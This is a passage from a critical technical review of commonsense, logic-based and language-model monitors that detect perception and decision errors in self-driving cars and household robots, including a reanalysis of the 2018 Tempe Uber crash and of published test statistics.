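The monitor is especially likely to reject reasonable descriptions of new things. If ConceptNet has no link from "delivery robot" to any category that may move, the monitor judges a delivery robot crossing the street unreasonable, even if the car passes many of them each day. In the test, the monitor rejected ten reasonable descriptions, eight of them because of ConceptNet. The printed code softens this rule by giving a default category to any word that has ConceptNet links but none to a category. The verdict then depends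 on what the default category may do, not on knowledge about the thing described.

Treating an output as unreasonable when the monitor finds no support for it makes some sense for a safety device, since it errs towards raising an alarm. But it means that the monitor's judgments partly depend on how well its knowledge base, ConceptNet, covers the scene. The monitor can flag a correct output because ConceptNet lacks the relevant facts, just as a conventional anomaly detector can flag one because it is far from the training data.

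Gilpin suggests replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a score, and mentions work that uses the distance between words in GloVe, a set of numerical word representations learned from text. A score could penalize unfamiliar words less severely, but it wouldn't help detect a plausible falsehood, which would score well. To detect one, a monitor needs other evidence about the same scene. Gilpin gets this evidence by combining the monitors of several subsystems, while another group uses the behaviour of nearby cars.

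### Checking perception against the traffic

The group, at the University of Texas at Dallas, began with a more ambitious plan. *AUTO-DISCERN* (Kothawade, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2021) uses 35 commonsense rules to choose the car's action, such as braking or changing lane, from a list of facts about the scene. The system can print a proof for every decision. It also checks for misread speed limits, after reports that a strip of tape could make a network read a 35 sign as 85. The program takes the lower of the posted limit and a reasonable limit for the surroundings. This catches an 85 in a city but would not correct a motorway sign misread as 35.

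For real street scenes, the researchers reported running times on hand-annotated frames, with an average of 413 milliseconds in the city. They argue that the system would never decide wrongly if its rules and inputs were correct, but a perception monitor exists because the inputs are sometimes wrong.

The group's later work uses rules to correct perception and leaves the driving to other software. Human drivers make similar corrections all the time. If your light looks green but a stream of cars is crossing in front of you, you have probably misread the light. Kimbrell (2025), in *Commonsense Reasoning-Aided Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, wrote a rule in Prolog, a logic programming language, that if a group of vehicles is moving across a junction, the car has failed to detect a red light.

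*Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning* (Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) developed the method further. A network converts images from six cameras into an overhead map of the surroundings, 100 metres by 100 metres. A second network classifies each nearby vehicle as following its lane, changing lane to the left or right, or going straight, left or right at a junction. The program then searches for groups of at least two vehicles that do the same thing close together within 20 seconds. A third network uses the front camera's images to determine whether a red light applies to the car.

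The logic program receives everything except the third network's answer. It infers a red light if, for example, the vehicle in front has stopped at the junction. If this conflicts with the network's answer, the system changes its output to match the program's conclusion. Similarly, when a group of cars changes lane with no junction or other exception to explain it, the program infers that a hidden obstacle is blocking the lane. A person can read the reason for each correction.

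The reason can still be false. A car may stop at a green light because it has broken down or the road beyond is full, and two cars may change lanes for unrelated reasons. The method treats the group's behaviour as true and changes the perception to fit, so a mistake about the traffic causes the system to misidentify the light. The inputs are also not fully independent, because the vehicle positions come from cameras on the same car, which are affected by the same rain.

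### What the traffic logic achieved in simulation

The researchers tested their system in CARLA, an open driving simulator, with 100 or 200 other vehicles in each of four simulated towns. The tests included bad weather. In the table below, accuracy is the share of all frames with the right answer, and recall is the share of red-light frames that the system recognized. The second column isn't in the paper, but it can be calculated from the baseline's accuracy, precision and recall.

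| Recording | Frames with a red light | Accuracy: network alone | Accuracy: with logic | Recall: network alone | Recall: with logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town 1, 100 vehicles | 56% | 48% | 95% | 14% | 99% |
| Town 1, 200 vehicles | 24% | 76% | 84% | 41% | 73% |
| Town 2, 100 vehicles | 78% | 24% | 67% | 5% | 66% |
| Town 2, 200 vehicles | 50% | 51% | 84% | 15% | 94% |
| Town 3, 100 vehicles | 56% | 41% | 55% | 5% | 63% |
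| Town 3, 200 vehicles | 81% | 26% | 81% | 10% | 84% |
| Town 4, 100 vehicles | 68% | 35% | 41% | 8% | 21% |
| Town 4, 200 vehicles | 32% | 63% | 69% | 12% | 32% |

(For the first row, Kimbrell and colleagues print an accuracy of 85% with logic. Kimbrell gives 95% for the same recording, with the same precision and recall, and only that figure is consistent with the others.)

The logic improved accuracy and recall in every recording, often by a lot. But the network it corrected was very poor, missing more than half of the red lights in every recording. In three recordings (Towns 2, 3 and 4 with 100 vehicles), a program that always answered "red" would have been more accurate than the combined system.

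The accuracy figures also don't show how often the combined system falsely reported a red light. In Town 3 with 100 vehicles, precision with the logic was about 60%. Given how many frames had a red light, the system must have reported a red light in more than half of the frames where none applied. Stopping at a green light is usually safer than running a red one, but a car that did it this often would endanger the traffic behind it.

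In the first obstacle test, a stopped vehicle blocked the lane. The network alone found it in 23% to 93% of frames, depending on the recording, and the combined system found it in all of them. But every frame contained an obstruction, so the test could not have produced a false alarm, and a program that always reported an obstacle would also have scored 100%. A group of cars was also changing lanes to avoid the obstruction in every frame, so the test shows that the rule works when its conditions hold. It is still unknown how often cars change lanes together when nothing is in the way.

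### Running the logic only when perception is uncertain

To save computation, Kimbrell and colleagues also tried applying the logic only to frames where the perception networks were uncertain. They distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness such as image noise, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from things absent from the network's training data.

The network produces an amount of evidence α_c for each of C possible classes. The probability of class c is its share of the evidence, p_c = α_c / Σα, and the epistemic uncertainty is C / Σα. With two classes and evidence of 18 and 2, the first class has a probability of 90% and the epistemic uncertainty is 2/20, or 0.1. With a tenth of the evidence, 1.8 and 0.2, the probability is still 90%, but the epistemic uncertainty is 2/2, or 1. The aleatoric measure depends only on the highest probability, so it is the same in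 both cases.

For traffic lights, the researchers added noise to the detector and used the aleatoric measure. With the logic, recall across four towns rose from 42–79% to 77–99%, and precision was at least 96%. These results are better than those of the first experiment, but red lights applied in most frames (about 64–98%, again by calculation), which makes high precision easier to reach.

In the second, harder obstacle test, the researchers put animals the network had never seen in training on the road, and used the epistemic measure to decide when to run the logic. The network alone missed every animal but was still 93% accurate in one town and 94% in the other, because few frames contained animals. With the logic, the system recognized 29% and 33% of the animal frames, without false alarms. The researchers attribute the remaining misses to the uncertainty estimate, which did not always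 trigger the logic when an animal was present.

In this design, the reasoning runs only when a conventional anomaly score is high. If the network is confidently wrong about a familiar-looking scene, the score stays low and the reasoning never runs. Keeping the reasoning always active avoids this problem but creates more opportunities to overrule the network when it is correct.

All of these results come from a simulator, and Kimbrell and colleagues list tests on real data as future work. Real drivers are less regular than simulated ones, and real networks would probably miss far fewer red lights, so the logic would have fewer errors to correct and more correct outputs that it could wrongly change. The method also needs groups of cars to learn from, and an empty road at night has none. The researchers favoured dense traffic for the stopped-vehicle test because groups form more often there.

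## Reconciling conflicting explanations from several subsystems

A monitor that checks only one output can't detect a plausible but false report, such as a woman crossing the street when nobody is there. A second sensor might reveal the error. If the camera network reports the woman and the lidar detects nothing at that spot, at least one of them is wrong, and the reasons behind each report may help determine which. Gilpin built the Anomaly Detection through Explanations (ADE) architecture for such cases. Each subsystem has its own reasonableness monitor, and an explanation synthesizer weighs the monitors' conflicting explanations to select which subsystem to discount.

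Gilpin took the idea from human committees, whose members see each other's work and can overrule a colleague who gets something wrong. She accepts that a committee is less efficient than people working alone, but it limits the damage one bad member can do.

### Three subsystems, one vocabulary

Gilpin's simplified self-driving car has three subsystems. The vision subsystem already produces words, because it labels the objects it recognizes. The lidar produces a cloud of points, so a program finds the edges of objects in it and describes their size, position and movement. The third subsystem, which Gilpin calls "tactics", consists of the brakes, steering and power. She applies the same kind of processing to their log that she used to explain skids, producing a summary such as "moving fast, straight ahead".

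Each subsystem has a monitor that evaluates the subsystem's description and outputs the reasons for its evaluation as triples, so the synthesizer can compare a claim about a laser echo with a claim about a camera label.

A verdict of "unreasonable" lowers the weight of a subsystem's output but doesn't discard the output. If the vision subsystem labels the same object a car, then a bicycle, then unknown, the labels can't all be right, but all three still indicate an object at that location, and the synthesizer can use this as evidence.

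When the monitors agree, the synthesizer only writes a summary. When they conflict, it builds a tree of all the reasons it must test. A user can delete a fact from the tree and see whether the conclusion still holds. Gilpin thinks this could be useful in court.

### The priority list and the goal tree

The synthesizer settles conflicts with a ranked list of priorities:

1. passenger safety
2. passengers' perceived safety
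3. passenger comfort
4. efficiency, such as a short route

Gilpin implemented only passenger safety. It has two conditions: the car keeps a steady speed and direction, and no object threatens it. An object is a threat if it is large, moving and near the car. In a slightly simplified notation, with x for an object and s for the state of the world at one moment, the rule is

Threat(x, s) ⇔ Large(x, s) ∧ Moving(x, s) ∧ Near(x, s)

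Let t be the state that follows s, and let v describe the car's motion in words rather than numbers. The passenger-safety rule is then

Drives(v, s) ∧ Next(s, t) ∧ Drives(v, t) ∧ ¬∃x [Threat(x, s) ∨ Threat(x, t)] ⇒ Safe(s, t, v)

To apply it, the program works backwards from the conclusion. It looks for a rule that concludes "the passenger is safe", replaces the conclusion with that rule's conditions, and repeats this until only facts that it can look up remain. The result is a goal tree:

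- The passenger is safe between s and t if both of these hold:
  - The driving is steady, which requires all of these:
    - the car moves at v in s
    - t follows s
    - the car moves at v in t
  - No object is a threat, which requires both of these for every object:
    - in s, the object is still, or far away, or small
    - in t, the object is still, or far away, or small

The "and" in the definition of a threat becomes an "or" because an object that fails any one of the three conditions is harmless. This makes the tree easy to check, but it also makes some dangerous objects harmless by definition. For example, a lorry broken down across the lane and a person standing in the road don't count as threats because they aren't moving.

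The rule also gives conditions that are sufficient for safety but not necessary, so a failed condition doesn't prove danger. A car that brakes for a red light may fail the steady-driving condition while driving correctly. The synthesizer nevertheless treats a failed branch as a violated priority.

### The Tempe crash in simulation

Gilpin's main example is the first reported death of a pedestrian in a collision with a self-driving car. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted for testing hit a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at a point with no crossing. A human operator in the car was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

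Gilpin and her colleagues recreated the crash in the simulator CARLA and analysed the logs afterwards. The monitors gave these results:

| Subsystem | Description | Verdict | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | label switches between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object | unreasonable | discount this output |
| Lidar | a large moving object | reasonable | avoid the object |
| Tactics | fast and straight ahead for the last 10 seconds | reasonable | proceed |

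The car can't both proceed and avoid the object, so the synthesizer checks the goal tree. The lidar's object is large, moving and near, so it meets none of the three conditions for being harmless. The synthesizer adds the fact that the object is a threat, and the passenger-safety goal fails. It concludes that the car should trust the lidar and discount vision. Because the car is travelling too fast to stop suddenly, it should "veer and slow down".

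In her general description, Gilpin writes that if a priority is violated, the machine should examine the subsystem concerned and discount its output. Here the lidar's report violates the priority, but the synthesizer accepts it, and it isn't obvious why the violation should count in the lidar's favour. The sensible reading is probably that a well-supported warning of danger outranks a recommendation to carry on, but the printed rules include neither that principle nor a rule for choosing to veer.

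Much of the input was also set by hand. Gilpin wrote the switching labels into the vision output herself. CARLA couldn't simulate a person walking with a bicycle, so she added noise to the lidar data and stretched the detection to a bicycle's length. In *System-wide Monitoring for Anomaly Detection*, Gilpin acknowledges that the rules were hand-coded too. She ran the simulated accident three times to make sure the results were consistent.

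She says the three subsystems are the fewest that can explain this crash and diagnose the errors in her other test. The simulation therefore shows that ADE can express a diagnosis its designer already had, but not that it would have found one.

### What the car's sensors recorded

Gilpin worked from a preliminary report, which listed the changing labels without attributing them to a sensor. She assigned them to the camera. The final report, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), attributes them to the radar and the lidar:

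| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (radar) | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object (lidar) | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle (lidar) | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle (lidar) | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and unknown object (lidar) | alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle (lidar) | stationary |
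| 2.5 | bicycle (lidar) | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object (lidar) | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle (lidar) | in the car's lane |

The software never labelled her a pedestrian or predicted that she would cross the road, although she was crossing it the whole time.

The cause was how the software used its labels. It predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal that depended on the label. A vehicle or a bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally have the goal of following that lane. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's past positions, so the woman appeared to be standing still. When a label lasted long enough for some history to build up, the software predicted that a "vehicle" or "bicycle" in the next lane would stay there. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the design did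 not account for pedestrians who cross the road outside a crosswalk.

The software detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held back braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After the delay, the software could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits. The design called for an audible warning and a gradual slowdown in that situation, and the warning came 0.2 seconds before impact. The car was travelling at 63 km/h when it hit her.

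The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, on which she was streaming a television show. Uber's inadequate safety culture contributed.

These facts undermine the division of roles in Gilpin's simulation, which has an unreliable camera and a reliable lidar. In the real car, the confused labels came mostly from the lidar. A monitor that received those labels would have flagged the lidar as unreasonable and signaled the synthesizer to discount its data, which included the best evidence that something was in the road. ADE could avoid this by using one monitor for the lidar's shapes and another for the labels that software attaches to them, but someone would have to know in advance that the fault could lie between those two stages.

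Gilpin also calls failed communication between subsystems the root cause of the crash. The NTSB's timeline fits a different explanation, in which the software's interpretations conflicted from one moment to the next and it lost its earlier observations.

### Whether a simpler rule would have done as well

A much simpler rule, to avoid any large moving object nearby whatever its label, would have led to the same action in the simulation. Gilpin's definition of a threat doesn't mention labels, and the lidar's monitor recommended avoiding the object before the synthesizer ran. The synthesizer added an explanation of which subsystem to distrust, which would help an engineer afterwards but wasn't needed to avoid the woman.

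In the real car, both the simple rule and the goal tree would have had trouble determining whether the woman was moving, because the software treated her as stationary each time her label changed. A rule that relied on the software's estimate of her movement would not have flagged her as a threat at those moments, just as deleting the fact "moving" from Gilpin's tree removes the threat. The rule needed a tracker that kept an object's past positions when its label changed.

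Uber added such a memory after the crash. It then replayed the recorded sensor data through its newer software and told the NTSB that the car would have recognized the pedestrian 88 metres away and started controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the original time of impact. Uber reported this result itself, and the newer software included other changes, so we can't credit the memory with all of the improvement. Still, this fix didn't involve explanations or a synthesizer.

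Early detection would have made stopping easy. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was about 74 metres from the point of collision and travelling at 72 km/h. Firm but ordinary braking, at a steady 2.7 metres per second squared, would have stopped it in time. The car would not have needed to stop suddenly, so the synthesizer's reason for veering, that the car was going too fast to do so, would not have applied. By 1.2 seconds before impact, stopping in time required more than 8 metres per second squared, which exceeded the software's limit of 7.

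The simple rule would make a car undriveable, because every oncoming car on a two-lane road is large, moving and near, and the rule would treat them all as threats. Gilpin's goal tree has the same defect because it doesn't consider where an object is going. Her simulation couldn't reveal this because it contained only one scenario, in which the threat was real. A useful comparison would test ADE, the simple rule and a tracker with a memory on the same hours of ordinary traffic, and count both false alarms and misses.

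### Scrambled objects in nuScenes

Gilpin's other test did measure false alarms. It used nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings from Boston and Singapore in which every object has a label and a box that gives its size and position. She used the small version, which has 18,538 labelled objects.

The labels and boxes in nuScenes are hand-checked, so there were hardly any errors to find, and Gilpin used a program to add some. It altered half of the objects in each frame at random. It gave some the label of another kind of object, keeping the overall mix of labels the same. For others, it changed the size of the box by a random amount of up to two standard deviations.

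The monitors could detect a false label because a label implies a size. In one frame, the program changed an adult pedestrian's label to "traffic cone", and the monitor reported that the object was too tall for a cone. In another example, the program relabeled a car as a pedestrian, and the monitor found the object too wide, too deep and too far from the street. A purely verbal check can't test grounding in this way, because "There is a traffic cone on the right" is a reasonable sentence and only the measured height contradicts it.

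A size check can't distinguish between objects of similar dimensions. It might miss the error of the network that mistook a child in a blue coat for a mailbox, since some mailboxes are about as tall as a child. The woman in Tempe would also be hard to classify by size, because a person pushing a bicycle is roughly as long as a bicycle.

Some of the inserted size errors were also impossible to detect. Suppose adult heights in the data have a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. If the program adds 10 centimetres to the height of a person who is 1.70 metres tall, the result is 1.80 metres, which is an ordinary height. The test still counts this as an error and records a miss if the monitor accepts it. Gilpin recognizes the difficulty and reports that much larger changes would bring the monitor's mistakes close to zero.

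She compared three settings and averaged ten random runs for each. The first had no synthesizer, so the system reported every error that any subsystem's monitor found. In the "single subsystem" setting, the system always gave priority to one arbitrarily chosen subsystem. In the "safety" setting, it used the passenger-safety priority.

| Setting | Missed errors | False alarms | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
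| No synthesizer | 7.3% | 7.1% | 85.6% |
| Single subsystem | 3.2% | 7.9% | 88.9% |
| Safety | 1.7% | 4.8% | 93.5% |

The safety setting was best on every measure, and it missed fewer than a quarter as many errors as the system without a synthesizer.

It is odd, though, that the misses fell. If the system without a synthesizer already reported every error that a monitor found, then choosing between subsystems could only remove alarms, which could reduce false alarms but not misses. In that case, the synthesizer must have added alarms of its own. One clue is that Gilpin's safety setting gives threatening objects a higher priority "to be classified as erroneous". If this means that the program flagged large, moving, nearby objects more readily, part of the gain may have come from a better-placed threshold rather than from weighing explanations. Gilpin doesn't report how often each setting caught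 false labels and false sizes separately, which might have settled the question.

The sample output also shows a worrying response to a correct alarm. After finding that the "traffic cone" was too tall, the system added that it was ignoring objects detected to the right. The label was false, but a real pedestrian was there. In the Tempe example, Gilpin insists on keeping a detection when its label is in doubt, whereas a car that followed the nuScenes output would ignore it.

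### When errors are rare

Each row of the table adds up to 100%, so the percentages are shares of all objects and can be used to calculate precision and recall. Of every 1,000 objects in the safety setting, about 500 were wrong. The system caught 483 of these and missed 17. It also raised 48 false alarms among the 500 objects that were right. Recall is therefore 483 out of 500, or 97%, and precision is 483 out of the 531 objects it flagged, or 91%.

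Half of the test cases were wrong, as in Gilpin's test of scene descriptions, which inflates the precision. Suppose that only 1 object in 100 is wrong and the monitor's error rates stay the same. Of 10,000 objects, 100 would be wrong, and the monitor would catch about 97 of them. It would also raise false alarms for 9.6% of the 9,900 correct objects, or about 950. Only about 97 of its 1,047 alarms would be correct.

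| Setting | Recall | Precision in the test | Precision if 1 object in 100 is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No synthesizer | 85% | 86% | 6% |
| Single subsystem | 94% | 86% | 6% |
| Safety | 97% | 91% | 9% |

At that rate, the safety setting would be right about 90% of objects, while a program that never raised an alarm would be right about 99% of them. That program would be useless, so the share of correct answers is a poor measure for rare errors.

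One of Gilpin's sample frames contains 69 objects. Even if all of them were labelled correctly, the system's 9.6% false alarm rate would produce six or seven false alarms on average. If 1 object in 100 were mislabelled, that rate would have to fall to about 1% for half of the system's alarms to be correct.

The calculation may be too pessimistic. With half of a frame scrambled, the system may have flagged some correct objects because of errors elsewhere in the frame, which would happen less often in a frame with fewer errors. A monitor could also wait until an object fails the check in several frames in a row. That works well if false alarms are random, but not if they persist from frame to frame, as they would for an unusually tall pedestrian. Gilpin tested only single frames because testing errors that last for several frames would have required tracking objects, which she considered beyond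 the scope of the thesis.

### What the synthesizer depends on

The synthesizer needs at least two pieces of information about the same thing. If the camera covers only what is ahead and the lidar only what is behind, their explanations can't conflict, and the synthesizer will summarize two unrelated descriptions. Overlap isn't enough, because sources can share a mistake. In nuScenes, the boxes were accurate except where Gilpin had changed them, but a lidar on the road may detect only the top half of a pedestrian behind a parked car. The measured height would then not match the label, even though the label is correct.

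The synthesizer also needs someone to choose its priorities. Gilpin calls this straightforward for driving, since the passenger's safety comes first, and would like machines to learn other preferences from their users. But her list doesn't include people outside the car, and the Tempe pedestrian counted only as a large object that might endanger the passenger. The omission would also matter for the school bus in Austin. The remote assistant's "No" conflicted with the camera images of the same signals, so the synthesizer would have had a conflict to work on. But a car can pass a stopped bus at a steady speed with no large moving object nearby, which satisfies the passenger-safety goal while putting children at risk. Gilpin's short paper says she kept the priorities vague to avoid some of the ethical questions about specific obstacles, but those questions still arise when a car has to choose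 between obstacles.

Two subsystems may also offer reasonable explanations for incompatible actions. Gilpin suggests simulating what would happen if the car accepted each set of claims, then choosing the set whose consequences are least bad. She leaves this to future work.

The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of natural errors. *Perception Challenge* (Gilpin, Amos-Binks and Dannenhauer, 2021) notes that data on failures isn't available and that collecting it would be unethical, because researchers can't just drive into bad situations. This applies more to crashes than to perception errors, which anyone with a detection network can collect by running it on recorded drives. Gilpin wanted to do this with the leading networks on the nuScenes challenges, but most weren't open source, and she found no trained model for those challenges that she could use. Natural errors would probably be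 harder to catch than her inserted ones, since a network is more likely to confuse two similar objects than to pick a label at random.

*Explaining Multimodal Errors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Gilpin, Penubarthi and Kagal, 2021) presented ADE again, with results on driving scenarios and data, and left other evaluations of errors to future work. Gilpin's *Publications* lists her work up to 2026, and none of the later titles refers to a new test of the synthesizer. A 2023 paper is titled *Semi-Automated Synthesis of Driving Rules*, so her group has at least worked on reducing the hand-coding.

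## Using language models to generate the reasons

Gilpin's monitors can use only the facts and rules people have written. Language models have learned a lot of everyday knowledge from text, so an engineer can query one instead of writing rules. Software first describes the scene in words, or passes the images to a vision-language model, which accepts pictures as well as text. The model then reasons about the objects in the scene, or about what the robot should do, and gives a verdict.

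As with Gilpin's monitors, these reasons come from outside the robot, so they are no evidence of why it acted. (The next section covers reasoning that the robot's own model writes.)

### Four questions about each object

*Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version of the method. It defines a semantic anomaly as an unusual combination of familiar things that can mislead a robot. One of its examples is the lorry carrying unlit traffic lights, which Tesla drivers have encountered on the road. A monitor that looks for perception errors would miss this anomaly, because a network that labels those lights "traffic light" is correct.

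Twice a second, an object detector turned the camera image into a list of short phrases, such as "a car on the road". The list went into a prompt for text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the time, which had to answer four questions about each object:

1. Do drivers commonly see it?
2. Could it affect what the vehicle does?
3. Can the vehicle drive safely near it?
4. Could it lead to an unsafe or unpredictable manoeuvre?

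The model then classified each object, and finally the whole scene, as normal or anomalous. The prompt included a worked example with a pedestrian carrying a bright green balloon. Pedestrians are common, but the car might mistake the balloon for a green light, so the example ends with the verdict "anomaly".

The researchers tested the monitor in the CARLA simulator, on a car that obeyed any stop sign or traffic light it detected. They built 20 ordinary cases and 49 anomalous ones: stop signs on billboards, traffic lights on trucks, and strange objects such as an elephant in the next lane. They also ran two conventional anomaly detectors: SCOD, which estimates how uncertain an object detector is, given its training data, and the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of ordinary drives.

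| Monitor | Anomalies caught | False alarms, all normal observations | False alarms, ordinary traffic-light drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 92% | 22% | 46% |
| SCOD | 30% | 7% | 4% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 48% | 21% | 4% |
| Language model with perfect scene descriptions | 100% | 8% | 15% |

The scoring overstates how well all of these monitors detect anomalies, because a single alarm at any time while the anomaly was in view counted as a catch. In the anomalous drives, the language model raised false alarms on 12% of normal observations, and a monitor that raised alarms at random at that rate would catch about 72% of anomalies that stayed in view for five seconds. But the Mahalanobis detector, scored the same way, raised three times as many false alarms in those drives and caught about half as many anomalies, so chance probably doesn't explain the language model's lead.

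The false alarms would still make this version unusable. At two observations per second, a rate of 46% means almost one false alarm every second on a normal drive with traffic lights. Perfect descriptions removed about two thirds of these, so the object detector that wrote the phrases caused most of them.

In another test, the monitors had to flag moments when the car's perception was wrong in ordinary scenes. The language model caught 9% of the errors and raised an alarm at 42% of the moments when perception was right, so an alarm made it more likely that perception was right. SCOD caught 80% of the errors, with a false alarm rate of 46%. The language model read phrases from a separate detector and had no access to the perception output it was judging.

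### Alarms that people agree with

Elhafsi and colleagues also tried the method on a simulated robot arm that put coloured blocks into bowls. In 250 episodes they added an object that looked nothing like the blocks or bowls, and in another 250 they added a lookalike, such as a spatula with a square purple head next to purple blocks. The language model flagged 86% of the lookalikes and 16% of the other objects, which is close to what a person would do. An autoencoder, a network that flags images it can't reproduce well, flagged 51% of the lookalikes and 24% of the other objects.

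Flagging the objects that people would flag was a poor way to predict failure. According to the published counts, the arm failed in exactly half of the 500 episodes. The language model raised an alarm in 255 episodes, and the arm failed in 130 of those (51%), so the alarms predicted failure about as well as chance.

The arm sometimes mistook a lookalike for a block, but it also failed for no visible reason, as when it repeatedly reached for an empty part of the table. Even with no added object, it failed about 30% of the time. An outside monitor can identify what ought to confuse a robot, but a learned robot's actual mistakes may have little to do with what a person would find confusing.

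### Judging the action instead of the scene

The monitor of Elhafsi and colleagues flags the lorry with the traffic lights even if the car handles it perfectly. To detect an anomalous decision, a monitor also has to consider what the car did. Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, therefore judge the scene and the action together. Driving past a stop sign printed on a billboard is normal, and braking for it is an anomaly. When a fire hose lies across the lane, braking is normal and driving on is an anomaly.

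Their monitor has two stages. First, a vision-language model watches a short piece of video and chooses the action that the scene requires: continue, slow, stop or wait. Second, the monitor sorts the car's estimated motion into one of five classes (continued, slowed, stopped, waited, moved off) and applies a fixed rule:

| Required action | Motion that counts as normal |
|---|---|
| Continue or slow | continued, slowed |
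| Stop | stopped, waited |
| Wait | waited |

The monitor reports an anomaly when c(a) ∉ M(ê), where ê is the predicted action, c(a) is the class of the motion a, and M(ê) is the set of motion classes that the rule allows for ê.

In one clip, a billboard above a motorway shows a red octagon with the word "STOP". The model's reasoning was that nobody would mount a real stop sign over free-flowing traffic, so its output was "continue". The car had braked from about 70 km/h to a standstill. "Stopped" is not an allowed motion for "continue", so the verdict was "anomaly".

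The language model also carries out the second stage, although this stage hardly needs one. The verdict follows automatically from the required action and the motion class, and the model got it right in 180 of 181 cases. It did much worse with raw numbers. In a test on 80 clips, the monitor got 54 right when the model received lists of speeds and headings with the rule, and 67 when it received a sentence describing the motion. A few lines of ordinary code would avoid this problem, so the hard part is choosing the required action.

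The rule is also coarse. It treats "continue" and "slow" alike, so a car that brakes sharply for a picture of brake lights passes the check as long as it doesn't stop. "Moved off" doesn't appear in any row, so the rule, taken literally, would fault a car that waits for a school bus and drives on once the signals are off.

### Hiding the outcome from the model

The video for the first stage ends 2.5 seconds before the end of the clip, so the model does not see the action that determines the label. If it saw the car stop, it might conclude that the car had a reason to stop. Its "required" action would then match the actual one even when the car was wrong.

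The researchers looked for this effect by comparing how often several models chose the right action from the early video and from the whole clip. On 72 clips, InternVL3.5-38B made 22 correct choices from the early video and 39 from the whole clip. Qwen3.8-27B, the model they selected, made 31 and 30, so it doesn't seem to have relied on the outcome. They acknowledge that the comparison is only suggestive, and a longer video also shows more of the scene. The early video can also contain clues to the outcome, because a car may start braking before the cut-off.

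The main test used 235 clips, 110 of them anomalous, from 15 families of scenarios. The baseline was the same model giving a verdict directly from video, without the motion data or the rule. Specificity is the share of normal clips that raise no alarm.

| Method | Accuracy | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-stage baseline | 74.5% | 0.536 | 0.928 |
| Two-stage monitor | 83.0% | 0.773 | 0.880 |

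The two-stage monitor missed 25 anomalies instead of 51 but raised 15 false alarms instead of 9, which is a good tradeoff for someone reviewing recordings.

The monitor was much better at catching needless reactions to harmless things than failures to react to real hazards, which are usually more dangerous. In a variant where a person chose the cut-off for each clip, with almost the same overall accuracy, it caught 65 of 70 needless reactions but only 19 of 40 failures to react. The model is prompted to distinguish physical hazards from pictures of them, which may make it dismiss real hazards too readily.

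The result is also less certain than one would expect from 235 clips, because the researchers chose the wording of that instruction from more than 30 versions using the same clips, and clips from one family resemble each other. After fine-tuning, the model was 93.6% accurate on new clips from families in its training data, but only about 73% accurate on families left out of it. The monitor in the table was not fine-tuned, but it still needs to be tested on scenarios that were not used to design it.

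### What generated video leaves untested

Real recordings of such mistakes are scarce, so Adejumo and colleagues generated all their clips with Cosmos 3, a video model from NVIDIA. They wrote 112 pairs of right and wrong behaviour and based 42 of them on documented incidents, including the one with the school bus in Austin. Because all the footage is synthetic, the results don't show how the monitor would perform on real driving.

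Each clip's label is the behaviour the researchers asked the generator to produce. They estimated the car's motion from the finished video and discarded or regenerated clips in which it didn't match the label. This makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes ambiguous driving, which a monitor on the road would often have to judge.

The generator also made the right and wrong versions separately, so the scenery may differ in ways that reveal the label. A better test would keep the same video and change only the trajectory. If the verdict changed as it should, the monitor would have to be using the relation between scene and action. Without that test, the extra reasoning step or the rule might account for the improvement.

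The monitor is also far too slow to intervene. It took a median of 46.9 seconds per clip on a data-centre processor, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 650 metres in that time.

### Explaining a failed household task

A household robot may take minutes to finish a job, and a mistake early on may have no visible effect until later. Liu, Bahety and Song (2023), in *REFLECT*, dealt with this by condensing the robot's records into text for GPT-4 to read after the event. Their summary has three levels:

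- The sensor level lists the objects in each frame, their states (such as "faucet turned off") and their positions relative to each other. It also labels sounds.
- The event level keeps only the frames in which something changes, a sound starts or ends, or a step of the plan finishes.
- The subgoal level keeps only the last frame of each step.

The program goes through the steps in order and prompts GPT-4 to judge whether the last frame satisfies each one. If a step failed, the program gives GPT-4 the earlier events and prompts it for the cause. If every step succeeded but the task still failed, the program prompts GPT-4 to identify what was wrong with the plan.

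For example, a robot had to boil water. At 44 seconds it should have put the pot on the fourth burner, but its gripper was empty. The event summary included the sound of something dropping at 36 seconds, and GPT-4's explanation was that the robot had dropped the pot on the way. In another run, the plan was faulty, and the robot put the pot on the fourth burner but switched on the second.

The researchers collected 100 failures in simulation and 30 with a real arm that a person operated remotely. Human evaluators judged whether each explanation was correct and informative. In simulation, 88% of the explanations for execution failures and 84% of those for planning failures passed. With the real arm, 11 of 16 and 11 of 14 passed, respectively. Part of the difference comes from perception, since the system received perfect object labels in simulation.

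The explanations also helped a language-based planner fix simulated execution failures. It fixed 79% of them with an explanation and 42% without one. When a cup was blocking the coffee machine, for instance, the planner without an explanation repeated the original plan.

Every episode in the collection was a failure, so these tests don't measure how often the method would report a failure in a successful episode. The method can help diagnose failures in kitchen tasks, roughly as Gilpin's program did for skids, but it doesn't use a mechanical model.

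### Erratic motion and stalled progress

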